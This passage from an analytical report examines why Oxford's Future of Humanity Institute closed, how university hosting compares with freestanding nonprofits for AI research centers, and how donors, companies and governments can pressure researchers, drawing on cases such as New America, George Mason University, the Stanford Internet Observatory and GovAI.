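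Oxford's name was especially useful to FHI, which studied human extinction and superintelligent machines, because many academics found these subjects ridiculous at the time. In a 2018 poem about FHI, Bostrom wrote that at Oxford "our unusual proclivities are shielded from ridicule". Parliament invited at least eight of the institute's researchers to present their work, and in 2021 Boris Johnson, then prime minister, quoted the FHI philosopher Toby Ord at the United Nations. Some of this attention must have come from popular books rather than the university, since Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had been a bestseller in 2014 and Johnson was quoting from Ord's *The Precipice*.

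Staff valued the connection enough that they were reluctant to give it up even when relations with the faculty were at their worst.

### Growth and money

Bostrom began by hiring three researchers. They had to take on some work they cared less about to bring in money, including a European Union project on the ethics of human enhancement. They also felt they had to write papers that other academics would recognize as normal research. Between November 2005 and July 2007, FHI counted 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and five books, which was very productive for a small group by the standards of a philosophy faculty.

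The success of *Superintelligence* brought in much more money. In 2015 FHI's researchers won $1.8 million from the Future of Life Institute, and the European Research Council awarded them €2 million for a project on decisions under extreme uncertainty. Open Philanthropy gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The Martin School, the insurer Amlin and private donors had together given about £4.4 million up to 2016. The donation behind the 2018 grant was then the largest in the faculty's history.

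FHI set up teams on biological threats and AI governance. In 2018, it started a program that paid promising young researchers to spend two years at the institute. It also gave scholarships to Oxford doctoral students in subjects from law to zoology. Just before the pandemic, its staff were squeezing in desks wherever they would fit.

FHI had trouble using its 2018 grant to hire researchers. Sandberg blames the unspent part on the faculty's limited capacity to handle hiring, and then on its freezes. Other universities and nonprofits also have trouble spending a sudden large grant well, so some delay was likely anywhere.

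### How approvals slowed the institute

Both the funder and the university had already approved the grant that took 308 emails, so the delay arose within the faculty. But one case can't show how long a typical grant took, and FHI's staff presumably remembered this one because it was so bad.

Hiring gave the faculty more influence over the research itself. The panels that chose FHI's researchers included academics from outside the institute, and according to Sandberg, some candidates had to have published work that those academics would understand. It was very hard to hire anyone without a conventional academic background, such as a postdoc at an elite university. Senior people whose subject belonged to another faculty were "nearly impossible" to appoint, which was a serious problem for an institute that wanted biologists, computer scientists and economists as well as philosophers. Sandberg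 adds that the rules sometimes kept FHI from hiring people from underrepresented groups.

Outside panel members serve a legitimate purpose by stopping a director from hiring friends or people who share the director's opinions. Bostrom had known Sandberg through the Extropians, a small online community interested in using technology to transform human life, and Eric Drexler, another early recruit, also belonged to it. The faculty didn't always block such appointments. Its staff interviewed Sandberg in 2005 and agreed to hire him, although his doctorate was in computational neuroscience.

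Slow decisions can also lose candidates who have other offers. A former member of Bostrom's team told Ough that FHI lost one recruit this way.

The most serious example of delay comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. Jan Kulveit, an FHI researcher, led a forecasting project that advised officials from several governments and reached 10,000 users a day. He wanted to expand it to give medium-range forecasts for the whole world, including warnings of a second wave. A donor offered to pay for the expansion, but it never happened because the university found the grant too difficult to accept. Part of the difficulty was that Kulveit wanted to use the money to hire outside software engineers.

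Kulveit concluded that universities process grants too slowly for a crisis, and worried that they would also be too slow for other risks FHI studied. His example is persuasive because a forecast of a second wave is of little use once the wave has arrived. A freestanding center could have signed a contract with the engineers as soon as its director and lawyer were satisfied. Some former staff believe the delay led to deaths. This is much harder to establish, because other groups were also producing forecasts and governments might not have acted on better ones.

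Oxford made it almost impossible to fire anyone, so Bostrom usually hired people at FHI for two or three years and extended the contracts of those who did well. Sandberg estimates that FHI offered extensions to about 30% of the people it hired. Short contracts let the institute take chances on unusual candidates, but they also meant that FHI constantly needed the faculty's help to replace people.

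### FHI's share of the blame

Former staff disagree about how much of the trouble was the faculty's fault. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran FHI's administration in the early 2010s, wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". When he arrived in 2011, his colleagues regarded the faculty's head of administration as a petty tyrant. Ó hÉigeartaigh began meeting the administrator monthly to explain what FHI wanted to do, and found that nearly all of it was possible, though sometimes only through a procedure FHI had been ignoring. The administrator later worked on Easter Monday to help a researcher's wife stuck at an airport with a visa problem.

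Ó hÉigeartaigh's experience suggests that the faculty was not initially hostile and that FHI could get quick decisions when it cooperated. But FHI was much smaller then, and he suspects that by its later years the two sides were too frustrated with each other for monthly meetings to help.

Many of the disputes were minor. The university criticized staff for using Gmail instead of university email and for traveling without risk assessments. According to Ough, FHI once bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, which left the faculty paying the monthly bill. These lapses made work for the faculty's administrators without helping FHI's intellectual independence, and Oxford could have been liable if an employee had been hurt on a trip without an assessment.

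Sandberg admits that FHI didn't put enough effort into university politics or its relationship with the faculty, and that it made "serious missteps" in communicating with the rest of Oxford. He also thinks it kept the informal habits of a small group for too long. By all accounts, Bostrom spent little time on relations with the faculty. He tried to protect his researchers from academic duties so that they could concentrate, and he protected his own time in the same way.

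Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had led the program for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. In a letter to Bostrom, which he shared with staff and some of the institute's allies, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but described him as a poor delegator who put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university. Somebody passed the letter to the faculty. Bostrom told Ough that it set the institute back administratively by about a year, which fits his view that the faculty was the main problem. But Cotton-Barratt had worked closely with Bostrom and wanted FHI to succeed, so his criticism deserves more weight than an opponent's would. Carla Cremer, another former FHI researcher, called Bostrom's leadership autocratic, thought he had ignored signs of trouble, and considered a good part of FHI's research low quality.

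FHI also asked Open Philanthropy to urge Oxford's vice-chancellor, the head of the university, to give the institute more autonomy. Staff told Ough that the request was badly received. Academics who believe in faculty governance would naturally resent an outside donor asking the university's leadership to weaken a faculty's control over its own staff. FHI may have thought the appeal was reasonable because ordinary requests kept failing, but the appeal probably gave the faculty another reason to distrust the institute.

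### The freeze and the closure

In 2020 the faculty stopped FHI from hiring and raising money. Every former employee Ough interviewed about the restrictions believed they were meant to throttle the institute. Many universities froze hiring that year because of the pandemic, which might help explain the timing, but not why FHI's restrictions covered fundraising or lasted for years with only occasional negotiated exceptions.

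A hiring freeze is especially damaging to an institute that relies on short contracts. If FHI had 40 people on first contracts of up to three years and extended 30% of them, a complete freeze would leave it with 12 people within three years. The actual decline was probably slower, since senior researchers such as Ord and Sandberg stayed to the end. By June 2022, FHI had only as many staff as in 2017. GovAI, by then FHI's largest team, had left in 2021, so the freeze did not cause all of this decline.

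FHI also lost the administrators who had kept it running. Tanya Singh, who had sometimes worked 22-hour days, left in June 2022, and the faculty lent the institute a part-time replacement.

Two events then damaged the institute's reputation. In late 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange collapsed in a fraud. He had planned to give large sums to work like FHI's, and several FHI staff had visited his team in the Bahamas. In January 2023 Bostrom published an apology for an email he had written in 1996, at age 23, which claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people and contained a racial slur. He called the email disgusting and repudiated it, but some FHI staff thought the apology insensitive.

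Oxford suspended Bostrom during an investigation and barred him from contacting his colleagues or working for FHI. According to former staff, the university then refused to discuss the institute's future with them because that was a matter for the director. In August 2023 Oxford told Bostrom that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere, and he returned to work. A few months later, the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts.

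The email cannot have caused the freeze, which began more than two years before Bostrom published it. A commenter on *FHI has shut down yesterday*, an online discussion of the closure, said they had been consulted in an earlier review of FHI's position at Oxford and described relations as "already highly dysfunctional". The email could still have affected the decision to close FHI. At the least, FHI spent seven months without its director when it badly needed someone to negotiate for it.

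One employee, the AI researcher Lewis Hammond, learned of the closure in March 2024 from a university IT worker who had come to collect his computer. FHI closed on April 16.

Oxford said it regularly reviews how best to structure its research and had decided after one such review to close the institute. It acknowledged FHI's "important contribution" and expected researchers elsewhere in the university to continue the work. Bostrom says he received a more specific explanation, that Oxford lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI. He asked whether the email had played any part, and says the university told him it had not. Oxford has not contradicted his account.

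The faculty's lack of administrative capacity explains the slow hiring after the 2018 grant better than it explains FHI's closure. Sandberg also says the faculty had too little capacity, but he treats this as the faculty's failing rather than a reason to close FHI. By the time Oxford decided to close the institute, it was far smaller than in 2019 and should have needed less attention. It also had money that could presumably have paid for more administrators.

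Within four months of closing FHI, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same faculty, with an entirely new staff and a greater emphasis on classical philosophy. This suggests that the faculty was willing to host big-picture research on AI, but not in the form it took at FHI.

### Why the faculty gained little from FHI

FHI and the philosophy faculty judged research differently. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the faculty's "currency" was well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI's was "cool ideas that could improve the world". FHI might consider a new concept that changed how officials thought about pandemics a major success, even if it did almost nothing for the faculty's standing among philosophers.

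The gap widened as FHI became richer. In its early years the institute needed ordinary academic grants, so it had to produce ordinary academic papers. Open Philanthropy's unrestricted money freed it from that pressure, as Bostrom wanted, but also removed one of the faculty's main reasons to value the institute. FHI's researchers also didn't have to teach, so they gave the faculty little help with its other main job.

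The faculty still had to do much of FHI's administrative work. Suppose the institute had 40 staff on contracts averaging two and a half years. About 16 contracts would end each year, and if FHI extended 30% of them, it would need to make 11 new appointments a year to stay the same size. Bostrom caricatured the faculty as hiring someone to teach ancient philosophy and replacing them 40 years later. At that rate, 40 permanent academics would need only one new appointment a year. FHI's long-serving researchers make the real difference smaller, but the work must still have been a heavy load for an office used to hiring philosophers.

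Hosting FHI probably brought the faculty only a modest amount of money. If the funder's current 10% limit on overhead applied to the £13.3 million grant, Oxford could have received at most about £1.2 million for overhead. The university would normally collect that money only as FHI spent the grant, and might not pass all of it on to the faculty. The rest of the grant was for FHI, so the faculty could not use it to hire its own philosophers.

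Ough writes that FHI had become larger than the philosophy faculty that housed it. This is unlikely to be true of the number of academics, because Oxford has one of the biggest philosophy faculties in the world. It may be true of research funding, or of the number of people the faculty employed directly, since Oxford's colleges also employ many of its philosophers. FHI was large enough to take up much of the faculty's attention and attract more public notice than the faculty did.

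Several former staff told Ough that relations worsened when a new chair took over the faculty in 2018. The £13.3 million grant and the two new programs for young researchers came the same year. The faculty's workload would have risen sharply under any chair, so it is hard to tell how much the change of leadership mattered.

FHI's host department had to approve work that it often had no professional reason to admire. A university center can avoid this problem if its hosts value its work. Berkeley's computer scientists could count CHAI's papers at leading conferences as successes in their own field, and a school of foreign service has obvious reasons to want the policy research that CSET produces.

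### GPI under the same faculty

GPI is a useful comparison to FHI because it dealt with the same faculty and shared many of FHI's interests. It studied how people can do the most good, including through work on existential risk and AI. The two institutes also moved into the same building.

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) wrote much more for academic philosophers than FHI did. Its publications list includes ten papers by its staff in four leading philosophy journals: five in *Noûs*, two each in *Ethics* and *The Journal of Philosophy*, and one in *Philosophy & Public Affairs*. GPI staff also criticized ideas popular at FHI in print. David Thorstad, for example, argued in *Ethics* that some well-known calculations of the value of reducing existential risk contain mistakes. A philosopher who thought FHI's worries were exaggerated could still see this work as good philosophy.

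The institute also took part in ordinary university life, holding 20 academic workshops and two series of memorial lectures, one in philosophy and one in economics. Its founding director was the philosopher Hilary Greaves. Her successor, the economist Eva Vivalt, took leave from the University of Toronto to run the institute, as she explained in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*. GPI could therefore recruit a director from another discipline and another country, though Vivalt already had the kind of academic career that a university panel would recognize.

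Ough described GPI as "less zany than FHI and more academically legible", and an academic with links to the faculty contrasted its survival with FHI's closure. GPI has not reported a freeze like the one at FHI. It was also much younger, and part of Open Philanthropy's support reached it through a charity rather than through Oxford. Open Philanthropy says two of its grants to GPI, totalling £2.4 million, went to operating costs. GPI's finances, as well as its publications, could therefore partly explain its easier relationship with the faculty.

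GPI closed at the end of July 2025, 15 months after FHI. Its website gives no reason, and neither GPI nor Oxford appears to have explained the decision elsewhere, so the closure isn't evidence that the faculty turned against GPI too. GPI's history also doesn't show that publishing in the right journals protects an institute for long, because GPI existed for only seven years, while FHI had spent about 15 years under the same faculty before the freeze.

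### Would another department or college have helped?

FHI's senior staff considered several ways out, and got as far as discussing a transfer to Oxford's physics department. FHI's staff suspected the philosophy faculty of sabotaging the plan but have offered no public evidence.

A science department would have been more used to large grants, fixed-term researchers and technical staff, so Kulveit's request for software engineers might have seemed less strange. Computer science might have suited FHI's AI safety researchers even better, since they were already publishing at AI conferences. But neither department would have been well placed to judge Ord's moral philosophy or Sandberg's work on the distant future. In a physics department, FHI would probably have had trouble hiring senior people from outside physics, just as it had trouble hiring them from outside philosophy.

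Joining a college would have been a bigger change. Oxford's colleges are separate legal bodies that employ their own staff, so a college could have hosted FHI and freed it entirely from the philosophy faculty. But the college would have taken on the legal and reputational risks of an institute that might be larger than its own academic staff. Its fellows would also have had to agree, and the proposal never reached that stage.

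The Oxford Martin School might have been a better fit, because it existed to support research across departments. One of FHI's offshoots did find a lasting place there, although it is much easier to find a home for one line of research than for a whole institute. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne had studied how many jobs computers might automate, as part of a program on future technology that began in 2011. According to Sandberg, their work continued in the school's own programs on employment.

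Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk began in 2012 with Ó hÉigeartaigh as its first executive director, and it was still open when FHI closed. It had a board of senior professors, most of whom did not work on existential risk. Ó hÉigeartaigh has said that he was one of many people who shaped its direction, and that he had much less freedom than Bostrom had at Oxford. A board like that gives a university's professors a stake in a center's survival, but Bostrom might well have been unwilling to give up that much freedom.

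FHI also discussed keeping Bostrom in charge of research and appointing a chief executive to manage everything else. This would have dealt directly with Cotton-Barratt's criticism and given the faculty someone to talk to while Bostrom was suspended. It would probably have helped more than moving to a new department, since FHI would have taken the same habits to physics or a college. But the change needed to happen before 2020, while FHI could still hire freely and had some goodwill left. Bostrom, however, told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" on FHI himself in 2019 or 2020.

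## Which host better protects researchers from donors, employers and governments?

Universities have a reputation for protecting unpopular research better than other employers do, but whether that protection covers an AI center's staff depends largely on their type of appointment. When Oxford let the contracts of FHI's researchers expire, for example, it didn't have to show that their work was poor or that they had done anything wrong.

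### What academic freedom covers

American universities usually take their definition of academic freedom from the *1940 Statement of Principles on Academic Freedom and Tenure*, which the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) agreed on with an association of colleges. The statement gives academics "full freedom in research and in the publication of the results", as long as they do the rest of their job. Their university should not censor or punish them when they speak or write as citizens, though they should be accurate and make clear that they are not speaking for the university. The same freedoms extend to university researchers who do not teach.

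Academic freedom doesn't protect incompetent research, and academics decide what counts as incompetent. The University of California's *Academic Freedom* policy gives the Academic Senate, which represents the faculty, the main responsibility for applying academic standards. Until 2003, the university associated academic freedom with "dispassionate" scholarship. Researchers there may now hold firm opinions, as many people who study catastrophic risks from AI do, if their work meets professional standards. This protects them well from an angry donor, but poorly from colleagues who don't take the whole subject seriously.

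Tenure makes these freedoms much harder to take away. The AAUP recommends a trial period of at most seven years, after which a university may dismiss an academic only for adequate cause or in a genuine financial emergency. It says the accused should get written charges and a hearing, and should be suspended during the process only if their presence threatens immediate harm. The AAUP's principles do not bind Oxford, which kept Bostrom away from FHI for seven months while it investigated an old email.

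An American university also has to adopt the principles before its staff can rely on them. Georgetown's board accepted the core of the 1940 statement in 1974, and faculty contracts there incorporate the university's handbook, according to Georgetown's *A. Preface*. A professor could therefore treat a violation as a breach of contract. Georgetown's *Appointments, Rank and Tenure* allows the university to end tenure only for just cause, but this includes incompetence, grave financial trouble and "major changes in institutional aims". A university that wanted to abandon a subject might try to use that last provision.

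### Researchers without tenure

Tenure protects Stuart Russell, but not the postdocs, engineers and students who do much of CHAI's work. Georgetown extends the rights in its handbook to all faculty, tenured or not, but a CSET analyst would have them only with a faculty appointment.

The University of California's *Academic Freedom, Protection of Professional Standards, and Responsibilities of Non-Faculty Academic Appointees* (2020) extended academic freedom to non-faculty academic staff across the university, including Berkeley, and let them take complaints to the Academic Senate. But it excludes researchers represented by the United Auto Workers, because they "have declined" to have the policy apply to them. The union's unit now has about 4,861 members, including project scientists and specialists, according to the University of California's *RA — Academic Researchers*.

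The University of California's contract with its unionized researchers, *RA Contract October 31 2022 to September 30 2027* (2025), has no article on academic freedom. But it requires just cause for dismissal, and the union can take a dispute to an outside arbitrator. An arbitrator could protect researchers better than a committee of professors who dislike their work.

The contract gives much less protection when money runs out. The university can lay off a researcher for lack of funding, lack of work or a change in what the laboratory needs, with 45 days' notice or pay instead. It has sole discretion over whether to make layoffs, and the union cannot challenge that decision. A fixed-term appointment ends on its last day unless the university renews it. A donor who dislikes a researcher's findings can therefore end the grant, and Berkeley may then lay the researcher off or let the appointment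 expire without anyone mentioning the findings.

The University of California treats students' freedom of inquiry as derived from the faculty's academic freedom, and describes its principles for students as "aspirational". A doctoral student whose tenured adviser supports the research is fairly safe. A student whose adviser objects can appeal to academic standards, but still needs an adviser and a thesis committee to approve the work.

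### What protects a nonprofit's staff?

In nearly every American state, an employer can dismiss someone for any reason that the law does not specifically forbid. The law forbids dismissing people for their race, their religion or reporting certain crimes, but usually not for publishing a report that a donor dislikes.

Berkeley's staff have some extra protection because the First Amendment restricts what public employers, including public universities, can do about their employees' speech. The Supreme Court has largely removed this protection from what public employees say as part of their jobs, but the federal appeals court that covers California made an exception for teaching and academic writing in *Demers v. Austin* (2014). Georgetown and METR are private, so their staff cannot use the First Amendment against their employers.

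| | Reason needed for dismissal | If the grant ends |
|---|---|---|
| Tenured professor at Georgetown | Just cause | The job normally continues |
| Union-represented researcher at Berkeley | Just cause | Layoff with 45 days' notice |
| Employee of an American nonprofit with no special contract | Usually none | Layoff, often with no required notice |

A freestanding center can improve on the last row by writing better terms into its researchers' contracts. It could promise to dismiss them only for cause, give them several months' severance pay, and let them publish elsewhere if it refuses to publish their work. The same promises are weaker in a board policy, because the board can usually change its own policy.

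A publication policy deals with less obvious pressure, such as a director who repeatedly asks for another round of review. It should specify who can stop a report, how long reviewers have, and whether donors see drafts. A sensible rule might let donors point out factual errors but leave the conclusions to the author. A policy on choosing topics matters too, since a report is easiest to suppress before anyone has started it. CSET bases its research agenda on questions from policymakers and on its staff's judgment of where more data would help.

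### Donors

In 2018 George Mason University, a public university in Virginia, released old agreements with the Charles Koch Foundation, which had given it millions of dollars. According to CBS News' *Documents show ties between Kochs and university*, the money paid professors at the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank at the university. The foundation could name two of the five members of the committee that chose the professors. It had similar rights on advisory boards that could recommend firing a professor who did not meet the agreed standards.

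The university's president, Ángel Cabrera, admitted that the agreements fell short of the independence he expected, but said they had not given donors control. The foundation's director of university relations denied that donors had even "a say" in hiring or firing (Hardin 2018, *Statement from John Hardin Regarding the Recent Press Surrounding the Expired Grants*). But the donor's nominees had two of the five votes, which gave them a say, though they needed a third vote to win. It is less clear whether they ever changed an appointment.

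The AAUP's *George Mason University’s Donor Problem and the Fight for Transparency* reports that the university then reviewed 314 agreements supporting faculty positions and found 44 potential violations in 29 of them. Bethany Letiecq, who wrote it, led the AAUP's campus chapter and had campaigned for the documents' release. The potential violations included financial burdens and a lack of transparency, so not all concerned academic freedom. Letiecq also describes a $30 million gift to the law school in 2016, which required the university to fund 12 faculty positions for ten years and to notify the donor immediately if the dean changed. The notification clause gave the university a good reason to keep a dean the donor liked, although it did not let the donor veto a change.

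Tenure did little to prevent any of this, because it protects people who already have jobs and the Koch Foundation wanted influence over who was hired. A donor can have similar influence without a seat on a committee by choosing a center because of its director, as Open Philanthropy did with CHAI and CSET.

The best-known freestanding case is New America, a Washington think tank. Its Open Markets team, led by Barry Lynn, studied monopolies and had become a prominent critic of Google. Google had given New America more than $21 million, according to Axios' *Researcher parts ways with Google-funded think tank* (2017). In June 2017, Lynn published a statement welcoming a large European fine against Google. A couple of days later, New America's president, Anne-Marie Slaughter, told him he had to leave, and the whole team went with him.

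In emails that The Intercept (2017) obtained, Lynn blamed pressure from Google for his team's removal. A member of the team told Axios that Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, had contacted Slaughter, but the team member was repeating what Slaughter had reportedly told Lynn. In *New America's Response to the New York Times*, Slaughter (2017) called the suggestion that Google had lobbied for the removal "absolutely false" and pointed out that Google had known the team's position for years.

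An earlier email is stronger evidence than either side's account. The New York Times later reported that in 2016, before a conference on monopolies at which Senator Elizabeth Warren spoke, Slaughter, the head of New America, urged Lynn to think about how he was "imperiling funding for others". So even if Google never asked for anything in 2017, Slaughter was already worried about funding by then.

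Like a university center, Open Markets was not a separate legal entity. Lynn's team responded by founding its own nonprofit, the Open Markets Institute. A tenured professor at Georgetown could probably have criticized Google and kept the job. Georgetown's CSET took money from Schmidt and Google's charitable arm in 2025. There is no sign that either donor has influenced its research, but an analyst there who wanted to criticize Google would be safer with a faculty appointment.

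Larry Ellison, co-founder of the software company Oracle, has far more power over his institute in Oxford than Google had over New America. The Ellison Institute of Technology works with the University of Oxford but does not belong to it. Endole's *Ellison Institute Of Technology, Oxford Limited* lists the institute as a private limited company incorporated in November 2021.

The institute's president, John Bell, left in September 2025 after clashing with Ellison and the institute's chief operating officer over a "downgraded vision". Ellison had reduced 10 to 20 projects to a handful and cut work on pandemic preparedness, according to *Larry Ellison scales back £10 billion Oxford science initiative* (2025) in Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper. He had committed only £2 billion of the £10 billion he was expected to spend over a decade. The institute was still building a campus in March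 2026 and expected to open it in 2027 (Kenney, 2026, *Historic Eagle and Child pub set for revival amid billionaire-funded Oxford projects*).

The university fared better than the institute's own staff. In December 2024 the University of Oxford (2024) announced an alliance in which the institute would invest at least £130 million. Cherwell reports that the university was still receiving £20 million a year after the cuts, plus £30 million for scholarships. Over five years, this would total exactly £130 million, so the institute may have been paying only what it had promised. The institute's researchers could not rely on the much larger sum in the same way.

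### Companies

Helen Toner was on OpenAI's board in October 2023 when CSET published *Decoding Intentions*, her paper with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels on how governments and companies can make promises about AI believable, for example by making a sacrifice that an insincere company would avoid. *Decoding Intentions* suggested that the release of ChatGPT had pushed other companies to rush, and contrasted that release with Anthropic's decision to delay its own chatbot.

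Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, objected to the paper. In an email to colleagues reported by the New York Times, he argued that criticism from a board member carried a lot of weight and was dangerous to OpenAI while federal regulators were investigating it. Toner defended the paper as academic research. The board fired Altman that November in a dispute that went well beyond the paper. When he returned a few days later, Toner left the board but kept her job at CSET.

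Georgetown gave Toner an employer that Altman could not influence, but a freestanding center with the same donors could have done the same. METR needs AI companies to let it test their models before release, and a company that disliked one of its reports could stop cooperating even if METR joined a university.

In 2025, while Elon Musk was suing OpenAI over its plans to restructure, the company subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it, according to NBC News. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a three-person AI policy group, said a sheriff's deputy delivered one of the subpoenas to his home. In it, OpenAI requested private communications about SB 53, California's AI safety law, as well as about Musk.

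OpenAI replied that it was reasonable to ask who was funding Encode, because the group had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case. This explains the questions about Musk better than the questions about SB 53. Tyler Johnston, who runs a small watchdog called the Midas Project, said insurers refused to cover the group after it received a subpoena.

These were mainly advocacy groups, but a research center could receive the same demand. A court can enforce a subpoena against a university too, but Berkeley and Georgetown already employ lawyers, and so does GovAI. A group of three people could lose months of work responding to a single request. A donor could help by agreeing in advance to pay a small center's legal costs.

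### Governments

The Stanford Internet Observatory lost most of its staff even though it had a wealthy university's lawyers. It opened in 2019 to study abuse of the internet, including false claims about elections and vaccines. Republicans in Congress accused it of helping the government censor conservatives. In 2023 a House committee under Jim Jordan subpoenaed its records, and a conservative legal group backed a lawsuit against it. Its founding director, Alex Stamos, stepped down that November. In 2024 Stanford did not renew the contract of its research manager, Renée DiResta, and told others to look for other jobs, according to the technology newsletter Platformer.

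Stanford denied that it was dismantling the observatory because of outside pressure. It said that the founding grants would soon run out and that work on child safety would continue. Outside pressure and a lack of money may both have contributed, because subpoenas and lawsuits make it harder for a center to raise money.

The University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public had worked with the observatory on the 2020 election and faced many of the same attacks, but it stayed open. One of its founders, Kate Starbird, was a tenured professor, while Stamos and DiResta were not. Two centers are too few to prove that tenure made the difference, and they also had different donors. But Stanford could let DiResta's contract run out without accusing her of anything, and Washington could not have removed Starbird as quietly.

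A university's disputes with the government can also affect a center that had no part in them. The University of California receives more than $17 billion a year in federal money. In the summer of 2025, the Trump administration suspended $584 million in research grants at its Los Angeles campus over allegations of antisemitism and demanded more than $1 billion to settle. That September, Berkeley, a separate campus within the same legal body, told about 160 students and staff that it had given their names to federal officials investigating antisemitism there.

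In November 2025 federal judge Rita Lin blocked the administration from using funding cuts and fines to pressure the university in this way. The AAUP, faculty associations and staff unions had brought the case, while the university had not sued. Researchers at a freestanding center may have no similar organization to act for them when their employer prefers to negotiate.

Georgetown resisted more openly. In early 2025 the interim US attorney in Washington, Ed Martin, refused to hire Georgetown law students while the law school taught "diversity, equity and inclusion". Its dean, William Treanor, answered that the First Amendment protects a university's right to decide what it teaches. That March, immigration agents arrested Badar Khan Suri, an Indian postdoctoral fellow at another center in the School of Foreign Service, which houses CSET. The government accused him of spreading Hamas propaganda.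 Georgetown couldn't stop the arrest, but it said it knew of no illegal activity by him. A judge ordered his release after two months.

A freestanding center that lives on donations has no federal grants to lose, though the government can still investigate it or challenge its tax exemption. In May 2025 the Federal Trade Commission demanded records from Media Matters, a liberal nonprofit that monitors the media. A federal judge blocked the demand in August, finding that it was probably retaliation for the group's reporting. By then Media Matters had spent about $15 million on lawyers in 20 months, much of it because of lawsuits by Musk's company X, according to the New York Times. GovAI spent less than that in all of 2025.

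### What outsiders can find out

Publicity discourages donors from asking for improper conditions, but George Mason University's gift agreements became public partly by luck. The university's fundraising foundation, a separate nonprofit, normally kept them. According to Letiecq, the university also had some in a filing cabinet, and a student lawsuit forced it to hand them over. In 2019 Virginia's Supreme Court unanimously ruled that the foundation was exempt from the state's public records law (Associated Press, 2019).

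Virginia changed its rules the following year. Under the Code of Virginia (2020), public universities must document the conditions of gifts that direct academic decisions, and of most gifts of $1 million or more that impose new obligations. Anyone can request these documents under the public records law. A separate law denies anonymity to donors whose conditions direct academic decisions, according to Plural Policy's *FOIA; public higher educational institutions, information related to pledges and donations* (2019). The Koch Foundation also promised to publish its multi-year agreements with universities, according to The Conversation's *Why some public universities get to keep their donors secret*.

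California's public records law covers Berkeley, so an outsider could ask for the agreement behind one of CHAI's grants. Georgetown is private, so outsiders have no similar right to see CSET's agreements. Georgetown's tax return is public but covers the whole university. CSET therefore discloses more than the law requires by publishing a list of its donors.

A freestanding American nonprofit has to make its tax return public, which shows its income, spending and leaders' pay. It can usually leave out its donors' names, and the return does not include grant agreements. It's therefore easier to learn what METR spends than what CSET spends, but easier to get the terms of a grant to CHAI than the terms of a grant to METR or CSET.

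Critics can also use public records laws against researchers by requesting years of a public university researcher's emails and searching them for something embarrassing, as happened to misinformation researchers at the University of Washington. A freestanding center's emails are private unless a court or an investigator demands them.

### Host, contract or number of funders?

A university offers large advantages to a professor who wants to say something unpopular. It has tenure and a faculty body that can defend it. A freestanding center could copy a university's tenure policy, but the promise would mean little if the center might not exist in ten years. A university also has lawyers, and a public one has to respect its employees' constitutional rights.

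For an analyst or engineer on a grant, the contract matters more. A freestanding center could easily offer better terms than the 45 days' notice that Berkeley gives. At GovAI's average staff cost of nearly $180,000 a year, six months' severance would cost about $90,000 per person, which is affordable if dismissals are rare.

Neither the host nor the contract protects researchers much when one donor pays for nearly everything. Suppose a center spends $10 million a year and has $5 million in savings. If a donor who provides 90% of its budget leaves, the savings will replace the lost money for less than seven months. If the donor provides 20%, they will last two and a half years, which is probably long enough to find another donor. A donor can also reduce its influence by committing money for several years at once, as Open Philanthropy did with its first grants to CHAI and CSET, but that influence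 will grow again as renewal approaches.

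## Can a center leave its university, or combine the two forms?

GovAI left Oxford in 2021, about a year after the philosophy faculty stopped FHI from hiring and raising money. GovAI told its supporters that the change was prompted by an opportunity at DeepMind for its director, Allan Dafoe, because Oxford would not let him hold both posts. Sandberg writes that the team left "to escape bureaucratic restrictions" imposed by the faculty.

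Both explanations are probably true. A university center that loses its director can normally look for another academic to lead it, but the freeze would have made that difficult for FHI. GovAI had already considered setting up a nonprofit, partly because it expected lower overhead. Most of its members worked at other universities, companies and think tanks, so they had less to lose than FHI's philosophers if the group gave up its Oxford status.

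GovAI had a reason to be polite about Oxford in 2021, because it hoped to involve five people from FHI, including Toby Ord and Ben Garfinkel, who still needed the university's approval. Sandberg had more reason to blame the faculty, since he wrote after it had closed his institute. The freeze came before GovAI left, which supports his account, but Dafoe's new job better explains the timing.

GovAI broke away gradually. Garfinkel became its acting director while still a research fellow at FHI. The core team at the relaunch had nine members besides Dafoe, and GovAI expected most of its collaborators to have other employers. It did not finish separating from its fiscal sponsor, Effective Ventures, until 2024.

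### GovAI's growth and its move to London

GovAI had about 20 full-time staff at the start of 2024, according to its *Annual Report 2024* (2025), and twice as many by the end of 2025. The facilities figures in the table are rough because GovAI gives them only as percentages of its spending.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time staff at the end of the year | 30 | 40 |
| Total spending | $6.07 million | $11.9 million |
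| Facilities and equipment | About $0.6 million | About $2.4 million |
| Three-month fellows | 36 | 81 |
| Fellowship applications | 9,700 | 18,000 |

Garfinkel puts the number of fellows in 2025 at 74 instead of 81, but on either figure it at least doubled.

Much of this growth came from public interest in AI. Applications for the fellowship rose from 670 in 2023 to 9,700 in 2024, well after GovAI left Oxford. But a center under a hiring freeze could not have taken advantage of that interest, and FHI, which stayed at Oxford, was shrinking when GovAI began to grow.

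It is harder to confirm that GovAI achieved the lower overhead it hoped for. Its operations team more than doubled in 2024, partly to take over work that Effective Ventures had done. GovAI also spent about $790,000 that year, or 13% of its total spending, on lawyers and other outside contractors, though some of this was presumably the one-time cost of becoming independent. GovAI may have been less concerned with saving money than with avoiding delays like the one at FHI that involved 308 emails.

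In April 2025 GovAI moved its British office from Oxford to King's Cross in London. It wanted to be closer to policymakers and other nonprofits, and to recruit from a larger pool of people. Higher facilities costs, including fitting out the office, account for about 30% of the increase in spending that year.

In November 2025 the British minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, and the prime minister's AI adviser, Jade Leung, spoke at an event at the new office. Leung had belonged to the Oxford program that became GovAI, so at least one of GovAI's government contacts came from its years at the university.

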